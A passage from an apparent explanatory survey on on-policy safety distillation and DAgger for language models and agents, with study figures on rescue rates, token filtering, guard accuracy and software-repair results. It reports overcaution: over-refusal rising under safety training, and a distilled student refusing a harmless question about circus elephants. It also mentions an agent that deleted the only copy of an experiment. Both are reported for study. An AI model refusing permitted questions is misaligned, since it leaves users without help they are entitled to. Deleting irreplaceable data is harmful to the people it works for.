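The teacher corrects the student less if the teacher also drifts as harmful text accumulates. Suppose that after a concession the student gives a 90% probability to continuing and 10% to turning back, while the teacher gives 20% and 80%. The KL divergence is about 1.15, which pushes the student strongly towards turning back. If the teacher has drifted to 85% and 15% after several hundred harmful tokens, the divergence is about 0.01, so the student gets almost no correction when it is most needed.

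Fu and colleagues measured this divergence on 500 harmful responses from Qwen3-0.6B. It was highest in the first ten tokens and had declined by about the thirtieth. A small divergence late in a response could mean that the harmful text has made the teacher likely to continue it too, or that the rest of the response contains few choices that matter.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, tested how well the teacher could recover from the student's unsafe text. They let the student write the first part of a response to a harmful request, had the teacher finish it, and counted how often the result was safe. Early in training, this rescue rate dropped steeply as the student's part got longer, even though the teacher had safety instructions in its prompt.

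The rescue rate also overstates how well the teacher recovers from unsafe openings, because it averages over all of the student's openings, including the safe ones. If 40% of the openings are still safe and the teacher keeps them all safe, an overall rescue rate of 75% means that the teacher rescues only 58% of the unsafe ones.

Liu and colleagues start training with responses of at most 128 tokens and allow longer ones only once the teacher's rescue rate at that length reaches their threshold of 75%. For Qwen3-1.7B, this happened after 50 updates, and the limit rose to 1,024 tokens. The table compares this schedule with fixed limits.

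| Limit on response length in training | Safe responses, average of four test sets |
|---|---|
| No safety distillation | 54.4% |
| 32 tokens | 80.3% |
| 64 tokens | 83.3% |
| 128 tokens | 84.2% |
| 512 tokens | 85.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 82.8% |
| Rising with the rescue rate | 86.1% |

The drop from 512 to 1,024 tokens fits the idea that late feedback does harm, but it is only about two points. Most of the improvement comes from the first 32 tokens. These tests also start from the request alone, so they are weak evidence of whether training on later tokens improves recovery late in a response.

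Much of the feedback also concerns style, because extra instructions change the teacher's punctuation and phrasing as well as its decisions. Liu and colleagues therefore kept feedback only at positions where the teacher's preferred token marked a turn towards caution, such as a word that introduces an objection. That left about seven tokens per response, compared with about 650 in ordinary on-policy distillation. This filtering and the length schedule together raised safety in Qwen3-1.7B from 83.5% to 91.2%. *SafeSteer* (2026) similarly limits the feedback to a small set of safety-related words in the vocabulary.

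Concentrating training on those tokens can make a model too cautious. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.1% on safety, compared with 75.6% under ordinary distillation, but its over-refusal rose from 5.4% to 14.6%.

#### When the teacher itself is over-cautious

A teacher can also be too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles text and images, as the teacher and put a list of safety principles in its prompt. The principles made the teacher's responses short and formulaic, and the student copied this style.

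A judge compared the distilled student's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50% would mean they were equally good. The judge preferred the student's answers 64.5% of the time on safety but only 25% on helpfulness. One question was about an image and how circuses train elephants. The original model described the methods and explained why many people consider them cruel. The student declined to answer, added some criticism of the practice and offered to discuss elephant welfare.

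The direction of the KL divergence probably made this worse. The version above penalizes the student heavily for producing any token to which the teacher assigns very low probability, but hardly at all for leaving out some of the teacher's alternatives. The student therefore tends to converge on the teacher's most typical response. *PolicyAlign* presents this as an advantage for safety, since the student avoids options that the teacher only weakly supports, but it is a drawback if the teacher's most typical response is a stock refusal.

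Wen and colleagues first corrected the teacher by training it, with the principles in its prompt, on a mixture of the original model's normal answers and safer answers rewritten in the model's own style. A student trained from this teacher beat the original model 77.8% of the time on safety and 81.3% on helpfulness. When the teacher was trained for five passes through the data instead of two, the student's win rate on safety fell to 55.7%.

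### DAgger for software agents

In an agent run, each step is a whole turn, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of the run. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied the original DAgger algorithm to this setting. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair real software, using a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher.

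At each turn, a random draw decides whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher acts often at first and less often as training goes on. The teacher writes its own version of every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on that version. This requires only the teacher's text, so the method would work with a commercial model whose probabilities aren't available.

A weak student working alone soon gets hopelessly lost, and labels for what to do at that point are of little use. If the teacher takes a turn now and then, the run reaches later stages of the task, and the student learns what to do there as well.

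| Training | 4B model, tasks solved | 8B model, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on the teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, with student and teacher sharing the turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The two models scored 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than with the strongest alternative on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. With 466 test tasks, chance could produce a gap of that size in one model, but the same ordering appeared in both models and on a second set of tasks.

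A separate measurement with the 4B student supports the explanation. Li and colleagues compared the student's predictions with the teacher's in states that the student had reached by itself. The KL divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 with supervised training, then rose to about 0.13 as training continued, whereas it stayed near 0.10 with DAgger. So more imitation of the teacher's runs eventually made the student less like the teacher in those states, the failure that Ross and Bagnell warned about in their analysis.

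This training improves competence, because the teacher is a good programmer and the test is whether the repaired software works. It would not teach an agent to ask before deleting the only copy of an experiment. The safety methods above, meanwhile, train on single responses.

A safety version would have to run an agent through long tasks in a simulated environment and label each turn with what a careful agent would do, including the turns after a violation. Sharing turns with a teacher might be a disadvantage here, because a careful teacher would steer the run away from trouble and the student would seldom reach the states where it most needs correction. Li and colleagues also tested a variant in which the student acts alone until a random point, then the teacher finishes the run. This variant solved somewhat fewer software tasks, but it seems better suited to safety because the teacher has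 to deal with whatever the student has done.

### How reliable the guard is

Training a model on its own failures requires detecting them. *Self-ReSET* tested its guard on 2,935 partial reasoning traces, using GPT-4o's judgement as the standard. Of the traces the guard classified as unsafe, 94.2% were unsafe by that standard. But the guard missed 904 unsafe traces, and its overall accuracy was 65.7%.

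These figures imply that about 2,590 of the traces were unsafe and about 340 were safe. The guard missed about 35% of the unsafe traces and raised false alarms on 104 of the roughly 340 safe ones, or about 30%. Its alarms were usually right mainly because the sample contained so few safe traces. If only a tenth of the traces were unsafe, about four in five alarms would be false at the same error rates. The actual share of false alarms may well be lower, because ordinary safe reasoning is probably easier to classify than the safe traces in this sample.

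False alarms do little harm in this method, because training from a safe prefix is ordinary reinforcement learning. Misses matter more, and the researchers report that some were borderline cases the guard missed because it requires two unsafe tokens in a row. The buffer and the prepared prefixes that a classifier selects may therefore both contain too few mild concessions.

If the guard misses an unsafe prefix, the model still scores 0 when its final answer is judged unsafe. But the judge of final answers comes from the same family as the guard and may miss the same kinds of unsafe text. The researchers sensibly used a different judge for their published results.

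Like the student, guard and teacher models have to handle text that differs from their training data, because training the student keeps changing the text they assess. As the student learns to avoid obvious harm, its remaining failures will tend to be the ones its guard or teacher is least able to detect.

### Failures too rare to sample

The 7B model gave unsafe answers to about half of the disguised requests before training, so it produced plenty of examples to train on. A frontier model would produce far fewer. A developer would need to sample about three million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million. Like the guarantees for behaviour cloning, DAgger's guarantee covers only average error, so it doesn't rule out such rare failures.

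Developers can make failures more common in training by using disguised requests or by starting from prepared prefixes. With either method, they must again guess which states matter. It seems sensible to train on prepared states for failures too rare to wait for and on the model's own states for the rest, but the experiments above mostly compare the two sources rather than combine them.

### Actions that nobody can undo

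When a model writes an unsafe sentence, training can restart from that sentence as often as necessary. Training an agent this way requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Developers can build simulated files and email accounts that do this, but the simulation has to be realistic enough for what the agent learns to transfer to real use.

Training a model to recover also helps less when an action can't be undone, so the developer has to make the wrong action rarer. For the agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment, the useful labels are those for the states just before the deletion, when the disk is full and the agent is choosing what to remove. An expert's own runs may contain few such states, because an expert would have freed up space earlier.
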